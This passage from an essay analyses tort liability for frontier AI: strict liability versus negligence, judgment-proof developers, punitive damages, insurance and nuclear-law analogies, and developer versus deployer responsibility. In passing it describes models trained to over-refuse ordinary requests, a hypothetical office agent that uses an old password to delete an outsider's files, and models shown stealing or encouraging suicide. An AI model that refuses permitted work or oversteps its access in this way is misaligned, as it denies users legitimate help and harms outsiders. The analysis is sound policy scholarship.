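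So far the victims have done nothing to protect themselves, but the architect could have kept a second copy of the drawings. Negligence gives people more reason to take such precautions, because careful developers don't have to compensate them. Shavell thinks this advantage is small where people risk injury or death, since they will protect themselves whatever the liability rule, but concedes that this reasoning doesn't apply to property, so the advantage matters in the architect's case. Even so, a court could reduce the architect's damages for failing to keep a copy, and few people will take precautions against a system they have never heard of.

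### Benefits to people who pay nothing

Now suppose that the charities' tenants benefit too, because staff with less paperwork arrange repairs sooner. This benefit is worth $4 million, but the tenants pay the developer nothing. The third block is now worth $9 million in all and still costs society $7 million, so the sale should go ahead. Negligence allows the sale, but strict liability prevents it, because the developer would receive $5 million and pay $7 million.

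Strict liability makes companies pay all the costs of an activity when they collect only part of the benefits. Ramakrishnan, citing the legal scholar Keith Hylton, considers this a powerful objection to the rule. He thinks it applies especially to general-purpose models because their benefits spread widely, like those of computers or the internet.

Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to change what models will do for their users. If a developer must pay whenever a user harms himself by misusing an answer about, say, safe doses of a common medicine, it may train the model to refuse far more often than it should. It may also prefer to sell to businesses rather than the general public, because some of the public will be mentally ill. A developer might hold back a model that finds security flaws, although the model would help defenders of computer systems more than attackers.

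Stopping every activity that can't pay for its own damage would also stop the sale to the charities, because this test doesn't count benefits to people who don't pay. A judge used this reasoning in *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine whose sparks burned a haystack, when he said that an unprofitable machine of this kind "ought to be suppressed".

Shavell's better answer is to combine strict liability with a subsidy. If a blasting job causes $5,000 of expected harm and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefits, the blasting firm ought to face a net charge of $4,000. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces that charge, whereas under negligence a careful firm pays nothing. In the office agent example, a $4 million subsidy would raise the developer's total receipts for the charities' block to $9 million, enough to cover the $7 million cost.

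In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) makes the same argument for AI. He suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for development that benefits outsiders, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to these. He calls letting developers leave their risks to other people a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The example shows why it is poorly targeted. Under negligence, the developer's implicit subsidy is the $4 million of harm it doesn't pay for. Negligence gives the right result here because that figure happens to equal the tenants' benefit. If the tenants gained only $1 million, the block would be worth $6 million against a cost of $7 million, and negligence would still allow it. The implicit subsidy also grows with the harm, so the most dangerous uses receive the largest subsidy.

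Ramakrishnan replies that governments could not easily measure the outside benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He adds that even a generous subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests. Suppose answering questions about medicine earns the developer $1 million, benefits people who pay nothing by $3 million and causes $2 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would pay $2 million in damages and so lose $1 million by answering. A general subsidy doesn't change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for those answers would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create one or that officials could run it well.

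This reply is strong on the details of a model's behaviour, but it may overstate how much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. Someone who gets a helpful answer about medicine is usually the developer's own customer, and may leave for a competitor if the model keeps refusing. Negligence liability can also make models too cautious. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that legal costs and mistaken verdicts have this effect, but points out that judges can dismiss whole categories of negligence claims early.

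The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law distinguishes users from outsiders. Weil observes that users can switch to another company when a system harms them, but outsiders have no such influence over the developer. A strict rule that covered only harm to outsiders would help the architect and leave most disputes about medical answers to negligence. It would not solve the whole problem, however. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. The victim is an outsider, so the developer would have to pay, which would discourage it from offering good programming lessons to everyone.

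### Research that nobody has done yet

Testing at $3 million was the best precaution available, but a developer can also look for a better one. Suppose research costing $2 million would reduce the remaining harm in each block from $4 million to $1 million. With two blocks in use, the research would prevent $6 million of harm.

A strictly liable developer would pay for this research, because it would come out $4 million ahead. After the research, it would also gain by selling to the charities without a subsidy, since that block would cost it $4 million and bring in $5 million. Safety research can therefore lead to wider use under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that already tests carefully does not pay for the remaining harm, so the research would save it nothing.

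The result would change if a court treated the failure to do the research as a breach. But the victim would have to describe research that nobody had done and persuade a jury that it would probably have succeeded at a reasonable cost. Weil expects negligence law to require only well-established safety practices, and says that van der Merwe and colleagues accept this limitation. The limitation is serious for frontier AI, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliable and the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet.

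Negligence is better at spreading a precaution once someone has found it. After one developer publishes a new test, its competitors will struggle to explain to a jury why they ignored it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this effect with extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. But someone still has to pay for the discovery, and under negligence the discoverer may do no more than raise the standard courts hold it to.

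Strict liability doesn't fully solve this problem either, because competitors can often copy the results of a developer's safety research. If a $10 million project would save each of four developers $6 million, it is worth $24 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. To address this, Weil proposes supplementing liability with prizes, subsidies and government research.

### Is releasing a model a matter of care or of activity?

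In the main example, negligence led to too much use because the court examined only the developer's testing. A court that also examined the decision to sell to the charities could have corrected this. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts would examine such a decision.

Weil's comparison with driving covers the choice of vehicle as well as the trip. When someone in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, courts do not normally consider whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. For the office agent, a comparable choice would be whether to sell a version that can delete files or a less useful one that can only add them. He also thinks negligence cannot cover harm that nobody knew how to prevent, because the only way to avoid it was not to carry on the activity, and courts seldom question the choice to do so.

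Ramakrishnan accepts much of this for driving. If a truck driver takes a longer road because it is prettier, the extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for choosing that route. He thinks frontier AI is different because the decision to release a risky model fits either description. One can call it too much of an activity, or carelessness in the activity of developing models, and he finds the second description more natural. Negligence law can also condemn a whole activity. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket there created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". (She lost, because the risk was very small.)

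A jury could sensibly decide that nobody should have released a particular model, especially if tests had shown it stealing or encouraging suicide. It would be much harder to decide that the developer should have sold it to bookkeepers and lawyers but not to charities, because the jury would have to compare the income, testing costs and expected harm for each group. The developer would hold most of those figures, but even it might not know the expected harm if the rate of harm was unpredictable. Judges may also refuse to let juries decide such questions, since the Restatement (Third) allows for a ruling of no duty where the complaint is that a company made a product at all. Ramakrishnan is therefore more convincing about the decision to release a very dangerous model, and Weil is more convincing about how widely a developer sells an ordinary model and what powers the developer gives it.

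The effect of scale also casts doubt on the American rule that exempts common activities from strict liability. If each block leaves $4 million of harm after careful testing, three blocks leave $12 million and 300 leave $1.2 billion. Shavell argues that the exemption therefore removes strict liability where it could prevent the most harm, and he reports finding no other country with such an exemption. Some economically minded scholars, including Judge Posner, defend it by arguing that common activities are usually so valuable that liability would hardly reduce them. Shavell replies that people can do somewhat less of a valuable activity without giving it up. For example, selling the office agent to bookkeepers is worthwhile even if selling it to the charities is not.

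### Paying to learn about a danger

The developer in these examples knew how much harm to expect. With a new model, a developer often doesn't know, but it can learn more by testing. A month of trials may be enough to measure the rate of a harm that is unpredictable today. Developers therefore have some choice over how unpredictable the harm is, and the law can influence that choice.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed this choice. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new version of the office agent has a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm. A test costing $500,000 would reveal the flaw, and a repair costing $4 million would remove it. The developer has three sensible options:

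- Release without testing or repairing, for an expected harm of $2 million.
- Repair without testing, for $4 million.
- Test, and repair only if the flaw is there, for an average of $1.3 million.

Testing is best, and a strictly liable developer will choose to test because it has to pay for the harm a flaw causes, whether or not it knew about the flaw.

Under negligence, whether a developer tests its agent depends on what the court examines. An untested agent has an expected harm of $2 million, so a $4 million repair does not look worthwhile. If the court considers only whether the developer should have made the repair, given what it knew, a developer that never tested will escape liability. It then pays nothing if it doesn't test, compared with an average of $1.3 million if it does. If the court also considers whether the developer should have tested, not testing costs it an expected $2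 million, so it will test. Courts can consider this when the test is obvious, but will find it harder when only the developer has thought of the test.

The one-bite rule for animals rewards ignorance in the same way. Adding a negligence claim, as New York has done, corrects this only as far as a jury can tell which tests a sensible developer would have run.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

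Strict liability encouraged testing in this example because the victims could always prove what had harmed them. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) is about products whose victims often can't prove this. Someone with cancer may need years of research to show that a chemical caused it, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If the manufacturer never does it, the victim's claim may fail for lack of proof. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling research into their products' dangers.

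This can reverse the result of the example. Suppose that, without the developer's test, only a quarter of victims can prove the agent caused their loss. A developer that skips the test now expects to pay $500,000 instead of $2 million. Testing still costs $1.3 million on average, so skipping the test is cheaper, even under strict liability.

The comparison with toxic products fits some AI harms better than others. The office agent's commands should appear in an activity log, so the architect won't need a scientific study to show that it deleted the drawings. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide will find the cause harder to prove, because the person may have had other reasons for despair. Tracing a cyberattack to a particular model may be harder still.

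Ramakrishnan argues that how developers release a model affects how easy such tracing is. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep records of what they do. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, criminals can use the model without the developer having any record of it. Suppose the hosted version would cause $4 million of harm, all of it traceable, while the downloadable version would cause $10 million, of which victims could trace only a quarter. A strictly liable developer would pay $4 million for the hosted version and $2.5 million for the downloadable one, so it would save money by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, if a court considered the hosted release careful and the downloadable one careless, the developer would pay nothing for the first and $2.5 million for the second, which would encourage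 it to choose the safer release.

Test results can also hurt a company by showing that it knew about a risk, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages or more for pain and suffering. Replacing negligence with strict liability would make that knowledge irrelevant to basic compensation but not to these extra awards. Ramakrishnan concludes that both kinds of liability discourage companies from investigating and disclosing danger, and that strict liability is worse in some respects and better in others. He finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because society relies on developers to discover what could go wrong. Regulators can demand tests or information from car and chemical makers. California and New York impose a much lighter obligation on frontier developers, requiring them to disclose some of their safety precautions.

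The incentive to remain ignorant has limits. A company needs tests to build a product that customers will keep using, and those tests may reveal a danger to outsiders. Under negligence, a company can also use a good testing record as a defence, as OpenAI did with its own in the case brought by Adam Raine's parents. Under strict liability, the record does not excuse the company from paying compensation, but the company still saves money whenever a test leads it to prevent harm that victims could have traced to it.

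These benefits do more to encourage private testing than publication. A developer can use a result to repair its agent without telling anyone, whereas publishing it helps competitors and future plaintiffs. Lawsuits can make some of this information public. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, legal scholars cited by Ramakrishnan, argue that negligence is better at this because plaintiffs have to investigate what the company did wrong. For example, private lawyers' investigations have helped start recalls of defective cars. Ramakrishnan doubts that this justifies making it harder for victims to win. Victims already have good reason to look for evidence of serious misconduct, since it can increase the damages they receive.

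### Compulsory tests and outside evaluators

Several changes to the law could give developers more reason to test. If a developer skipped an obvious test, a court could presume that its agent caused the loss unless the developer proved otherwise. In the example with the hidden flaw, this would raise the developer's expected payment without testing from $500,000 back towards $2 million, making testing the cheaper option again. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that did not employ credible independent evaluators. Tripling the damages for a developer that had not tested would raise its expected payment to $1.5 million, just above the $1.3 million cost of testing. But extra damages do not help victims who cannot prove causation, and they have little effect on a company that could not pay them.

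The law could also stop plaintiffs from using a company's test results against it. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove fault with evidence that a defendant made repairs after an accident, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. A similar protection for tests done before an accident would weaken victims' cases much more under negligence than under strict liability, because those tests may be their best evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, though they might still need the results to prove causation.

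Compulsory testing would deal with the incentive more directly, because a developer that must spend $500,000 on the test can no longer save money by remaining ignorant. If the test reveals the flaw, then under either rule repairing it for $4 million is cheaper than paying for $10 million of harm, as long as victims can use the result. The choice of rule would then mainly affect how widely the developer sells the agent and whether it pays for new safety research. However, a regulator can require only tests it knows about. Weil argues that fixed rules are good at spreading established practices but give companies little reason to look for new ones, so compulsory tests would help least with harm that is unpredictable in kind.

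Outside evaluators can look beyond a fixed list. An experienced examiner may notice odd behaviour in one test and devise another to find its cause, even if no regulator thought of either. If an evaluator such as METR found the office agent's flaw and told the developer, the developer could not later claim it had not known. A published report would also make the danger easier for other developers to foresee, which would affect negligence claims against them. Evaluators can also correct a company's account of an incident, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack.

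Ramakrishnan points out that evaluators who depend on a developer's voluntary cooperation for access to its models have a strong reason not to jeopardise that access. A developer that expects an evaluator's report to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in court has a reason to restrict or end that access. Competitors that never invited evaluators would not face the same evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent examiners the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

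## When the damage is larger than the developer can pay

Examining developers before anyone is hurt matters most for disasters too large for any later payment to cover. A company that owns $5 billion loses $5 billion whether a court orders it to pay $10 billion or $200 billion, so the larger figure gives it no further reason to be careful. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe.

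*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the company would bear only a small part of those losses, it may build a plant that is not worth its risks and then spend too little on safety. Shavell proved that under strict liability, companies take more care the more they own, and a poor enough company takes none. Under negligence, a poor company takes the same care as it would under strict liability, but companies start taking full care at a level of assets below the possible loss, because full care frees them from liability.

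### Three safety plans

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue that negligence is the better rule for AI catastrophes. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. It can adopt a safety plan costing $10 million, $50 million or $200 million, which would leave a 1, 0.5 or 0.1 percent chance of the catastrophe, respectively. He does not calculate the totals, but the table gives them in millions of dollars, based on his figures.

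| Safety plan | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2,000 | 2,010 | 60 |
| $50 million | 1,000 | 1,050 | 75 |
| $200 million | 200 | 400 | 205 |

The $200 million plan is by far the best for society. But a strictly liable developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has, so it will choose the $10 million plan, which costs it $60 million in all, including the expected loss.

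Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive plans, as long as courts consider how far each plan reduces the risk when they decide what counts as reasonable care. His figures support this only for the $50 million plan. If a court accepts that plan as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. But if the court requires the $200 million plan, complying costs $200 million and ignoring the requirement still costs about $60 million, so the developer will adopt the $10 million plan, as it would under strict liability. With that plan it expects to pay only $50 million in damages, so escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to it, whatever standard the court sets.

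On the same figures, if a court applying negligence required the $200 million plan, a developer would adopt it once its assets passed $30 billion. Under strict liability, it would do so once they passed $37.5 billion. Negligence therefore does slightly better in that range, but it can also do worse. If the court required only the $50 million plan, a very rich developer would choose that plan under negligence but the $200 million plan under strict liability.

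*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds, contrary to Shavell, that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money. If a strictly liable company goes bankrupt, victims would have taken the money it spent on safety anyway, so the chance of bankruptcy makes safety slightly cheaper for the company. AI safety costs money, but this effect is tiny when disaster is unlikely. A 0.1 percent chance of bankruptcy reduces the real cost of the $200 million plan by only $200,000.

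Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell the directors that following the best safety practices will give the company some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers who worry less about legal risk may make the decision instead. This difference may well matter in practice, but only if the directors overestimate what that protection is worth to a company with so little to lose.

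### How much developers have to lose

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) surveyed the finances of frontier developers in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the $37.5 billion threshold. The younger companies were harder to assess. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but both were losing money, and most of their assets were algorithms and the skills of employees who could leave. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the largest American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year.

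A company's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because investors might flee after a disaster. It is a better guide to how strongly liability deters the owners, who would lose the whole business in a bankruptcy. Trout was surprised to conclude that the leading developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause was not the main reason to expect too little care from them. He puts more weight on the race for customers, safety research that competitors can copy, and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

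This is reassuring for a $200 billion catastrophe but not for a much larger one. Ramakrishnan also imagines damage of $1 trillion to $5 trillion. Suppose the loss would be $5 trillion and a $2 billion plan would reduce the chance of it from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. This plan would cost $1.8 billion more than the $200 million one and prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm. But a company with $500 billion at stake would reduce its own expected loss by only $450 million, so it would refuse the plan under either rule.

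### Charging for disasters that have not happened

Weil thinks that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model caused a smaller harm that could be compensated, its developer would pay compensation plus punitive damages for having risked a related disaster.

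A simple formula for such a charge is:

punitive damages per case = w × U ÷ N

Here U is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, N is the expected number of related smaller cases that reach court, and w is a weight from 0 to 1 for how closely the two risks are linked.

Suppose the developer with the $10 million plan also expects its models to commit four smaller break-ins, each costing a victim $10 million. U is $2 billion, ignoring the small part of a catastrophe that the developer could pay for. If the same weakness causes both kinds of harm, w is 1, and the developer owes an extra $500 million for each break-in, which it can afford to pay four times. If the $200 million plan reduces both risks by the same proportion, it cuts the developer's expected payments from about $2 billion to about $200 million, so the developer will now choose it.

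The weight matters because a developer might otherwise prevent only the small incidents. A filter that blocked the four break-ins would save the developer $2 billion in punitive damages even if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1 percent. Weil agrees, in a comment on his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate these warning incidents without doing much about the larger risk. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The case of the office agent that deleted the architect's drawings might qualify, because teaching agents not to use other people's passwords could also make more powerful models safer, but a chatbot's misstatement of an airline's refund policy probably would not.

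Judges would struggle to apply this test, since nobody fully understands why models misbehave. They would also have to estimate U, which depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put that probability at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent, the charge for each break-in would be $500 million under the first estimate and $5 million under the second.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The $500 million charge is 50 times the victim's loss. At nine times, each case would yield $90 million, and four cases would recover $360 million of the $2 billion. The Court has sometimes allowed higher ratios where a defendant's conduct could have done much more damage than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993),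 it upheld a $10 million punitive award to a company that had lost only $19,000. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt is outside the case, which is probably a more serious problem for Weil than the ratio.

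Courts would also have to stop requiring malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that these changes are a lot to ask of judges and considers legislation more likely. A statute would give developers advance notice, though it could not override the constitutional limits. A legislature might partly avoid those limits by making the charge a civil penalty payable to the state, but courts can strike down excessive fines too.

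Even with suitable legislation, the method depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter developers enough if the most important dangers produce no near misses. A model might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or its first serious misuse might be the release of a virus. N would then be close to zero, and a court would have no case in which to impose the charge.

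### When insurers make companies safer

Insurers charge for a risk before any accident happens. In Ramakrishnan's example, an insurer covering the full $200 billion would charge at least $2 billion if the developer adopted the $10 million plan, but could charge as little as $200 million under the $200 million plan. The developer would choose the $200 million plan because it would save $1.8 billion in premiums.

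A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, so someone has to require it to. In Shavell's illustration, a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, and 70 percent of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. For the developer with $5 billion, the share would be 97.5 percent.

But compulsory insurance can make a developer less careful. If the insurer cannot observe the developer's care, it has to charge the same premium regardless. A fully insured developer then gains nothing from taking care, and in Shavell's model it takes none. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that such requirements tend to weaken incentives to take care when insurers cannot see what their customers do. An insurer could check fairly easily whether a developer's test network is isolated, but would find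 it much harder to judge whether a new training method had made a model less deceptive.

Trout's article tries to explain when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped customers conceal damaging information, which reduces what the customers owe without preventing any harm. Trout expects insurers to reduce harm most when they specialise, face little competition, and sell a few very large policies against rare disasters. Clear, strict liability also helps, because the insurer gains less from legal disputes over whether its customer was careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

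Few current insurance policies mention AI explicitly, so many businesses may be covered by general wording, which courts usually interpret in the customer's favour. As losses grow, more insurers are excluding AI. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model shut down an electricity grid would probably not be covered.

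Trout recommends requiring a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Insurers told him they might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers do not.

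On Ramakrishnan's figures, a $2 billion insurance policy would not by itself change which safety plan a strictly liable developer chooses. It would raise the amount at stake from $5 billion to $7 billion. Even if the premium perfectly reflected the developer's safety plan, the $10 million plan would still be the cheapest, at $80 million in all compared with $85 million for the $50 million plan. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. With that much cover, the developer would choose the $50 million plan, but still not the $200 million one.

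The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not adopt the $200 million plan, but it would have little reason to. With only $2 billion at risk, that plan would save the insurer $18 million in expected claims compared with the $10 million plan, while costing the developer an extra $190 million. Trout's proposal therefore depends heavily on the other things a specialist insurer might do, such as paying for research that all its customers could use.

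Trout discusses a criticism by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could tell which developers were safer. Cyber insurers have had similar trouble and tend to set premiums by a customer's size and industry. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage developers from releasing risky models too widely. He adds that insurers can require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with a second login step. Both points are reasonable, but they apply best to precautions that the insurer already understands.

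### Copying nuclear law

When the American government first licensed commercial nuclear power, most electricity companies would not build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not supply enough of it. To address both problems, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, channelled liability to them, limited the total, and committed the government to help with larger losses. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, the limit is the maximum insurance available to the industry. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1975 amendment made every operator contribute after a major accident at any plant.

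Europe's Paris Convention has several layers of cover too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national governments and €300 million from a fund shared between countries. The total of €1.5 billion would pay for less than 1 percent of the cost of the catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would be strictly liable for these events and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, so insurers would not have to cover the same accident for several companies, and there would be less litigation over who was responsible. A cap on liability would keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits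 what developers pay, so a cap well above their assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement.

Trout suggests that raising the liability cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if legislators copied the American formula literally, they would set the cap at whatever insurers could supply, perhaps $20 billion. Under strict liability with that cap, even Alphabet would prefer the $50 million plan, at a total cost of $150 million, to the $200 million plan, at $220 million. Without a cap, Alphabet would have reason to choose the $200 million plan because of its wealth. A low cap therefore weakens deterrence for developers rich enough to pay and leaves more victims without compensation.

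Nuclear insurance gives some support to Trout's view that insurers can assess rare disasters. His later article describes a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. But insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The industry created its most effective safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after that accident, and relied on regulators who could close a plant.

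Nuclear plants are also easier to insure than AI models. They stay in one place, and engineers understand how they fail, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and cannot fully explain what the models do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Defining an incident has been difficult even in American nuclear law. Operators lose many of their usual defences only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it declined to do so for Three Mile Island. Trout's definition, which includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, would be even harder to apply.

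### Harms that no court could compensate

Legislators could also let only rich companies develop frontier models. Shavell objects that minimum-asset rules exclude companies that would willingly pay for the harm they can expect to cause. If a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000, a company able to pay $100,000 may be a suitable owner. On Ramakrishnan's figures, the asset minimum would have to be about $37.5 billion, so only a handful of companies could develop frontier models. Shavell also considers making a parent company or other richer party liable. This helps if that party can control the risk, but even the richest investor could not pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

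Some harms, such as human extinction, would leave no plaintiffs to compensate and no court to hear a claim. Commercial insurers cannot cover that risk and have no reason to charge for it, since they would never have to pay a claim. Trout suggests that governments charge developers a premium for such risks in advance and spend the money on safety. The premium would work like a tax on risk and would not depend on a smaller accident happening first. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as the judges in Weil's proposal, and developers could dispute every estimate.

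Safety rules avoid some of this difficulty, because a regulator can require the $200 million plan without knowing whether the developer could pay for a disaster. But the regulator has to know what to require, as with compulsory tests. Shavell adds that a developer that obeys the rules pays nothing for the remaining danger, so it may continue an activity that is not worth its risks. He also mentions criminal penalties, since prison may deter a manager when the company's bankruptcy would not.

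In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability alone is not an effective way to provide public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. A defence against engineered viruses would be one example. A developer could not recover the cost of such a defence through lower damages if the disaster it prevented would have bankrupted the company.

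## Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

Most AI accidents will be small enough for someone to pay for, but several companies may have contributed to the same accident. The older strict liability rules each apply to a particular person, either the owner or possessor of a dangerous animal or whoever carries on a dangerous activity. That person is usually easy to identify when an elephant or dynamite causes the harm, but harder to identify when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third deploys it.

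In the office agent's case, the developer owns the weights and runs the model on its own computers. The bookkeeping firm has only the right to send requests, so on a literal reading the developer is the keeper. But the firm chose the task, gave the agent access to its files and profited from the work, so a court could reasonably decide that the firm was carrying on the activity.

### Why sellers usually escape strict liability

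American courts generally apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Oregon Supreme Court followed this rule in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985). During a jailbreak in 1982, an inmate shot Irving Burkett in the head with a pistol small enough to pass as a belt buckle ornament. Burkett sued the manufacturers, arguing that designing and selling such guns was abnormally dangerous.

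The court disagreed. It had imposed strict liability for blasting, burning fields and spraying herbicide from aircraft because the danger was part of those activities, whereas selling a gun that works properly is dangerous only because of what somebody later does with it. The judges thought a claim about using the pistol might arguably qualify for strict liability, but not one about making or selling it. Comment g to section 20 of the Restatement (Third), which Ramakrishnan cites alongside *Burkett*, also attributes the danger of guns to their "improper use".

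If courts treated models like guns, deployers would face strict liability, and victims could sue developers only under other rules, such as negligence. Those rules can still matter a lot. Congress has protected gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but Giffords' *Federal Law on Immunity Statutes* lists an exception for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it.

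The comparison with guns is weak for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer's computers produce every command the office agent issues, while a gunmaker takes no part in the shooting. The gun in *Burkett* also worked as a criminal wanted, but nobody wanted the agent to delete the drawings. The seller rule therefore protects developers best when somebody else runs the model and deliberately uses it to do harm.

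### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

Supporters of developer liability point out that the developer can change the model, receives reports from all its customers, and usually has more money than they do, so it is more likely to be able to pay damages. But wealth should not be the only test, because the richest company involved would then always pay, even for an accident that only its customer could have prevented.

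Economists would place liability on whoever can most cheaply reduce the risk or learn about it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) similarly proposes holding liable the party best placed to minimise the risk and manage the cost of any harm that still occurs.

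If the office agent destroys an outsider's files once in 10 million tasks, and 10,000 firms each give it 2,000 tasks a day, the developer will see about two incidents a day. A single firm will wait nearly 14 years, on average, for its first, so the developer is far better placed to learn about the problem.

The developer may also be able to fix the problem more cheaply. If human approval for deletions costs each of 10,000 firms $20,000 a year, the total is $200 million a year. Training the model to leave unfamiliar storage alone might cost the developer $10 million. But the bookkeeping firm could have removed the contractor's old password in a few minutes, and the developer had no reason to know it was there. The company that can prevent the harm most cheaply can differ from one precaution to the next, even within a single accident, so a good rule should expose both companies to some liability.

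### Four ways of supplying a model

The case for developer liability is strong when customers use a model through the developer's servers. The developer can keep records, correct the model for everyone at once and cut off a customer who is causing harm. It can therefore prevent most of the model's own misbehaviour at a lower cost than anyone else.

The case for making the developer pay is weaker when a user deliberately misuses the system. In Ramakrishnan's example, a pupil learns enough from an AI coding tutor to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The pupil could easily have avoided the theft, whereas the developer could have prevented it only by teaching everyone less or investigating its pupils. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should not be liable merely because its lessons made the theft possible. Courts have similarly ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving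 licences. The developer's liability should change if the pupil tells the tutor whose wallet he plans to rob, because the developer could train the model to refuse such requests without making it worse for honest pupils.

When a customer adapts a model, the customer and the developer each have some control over how it behaves. If a university's careless retraining leads to a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. The cheapest-avoider test supports this view, since the university chose the extra training data and could have checked the results against known cases.

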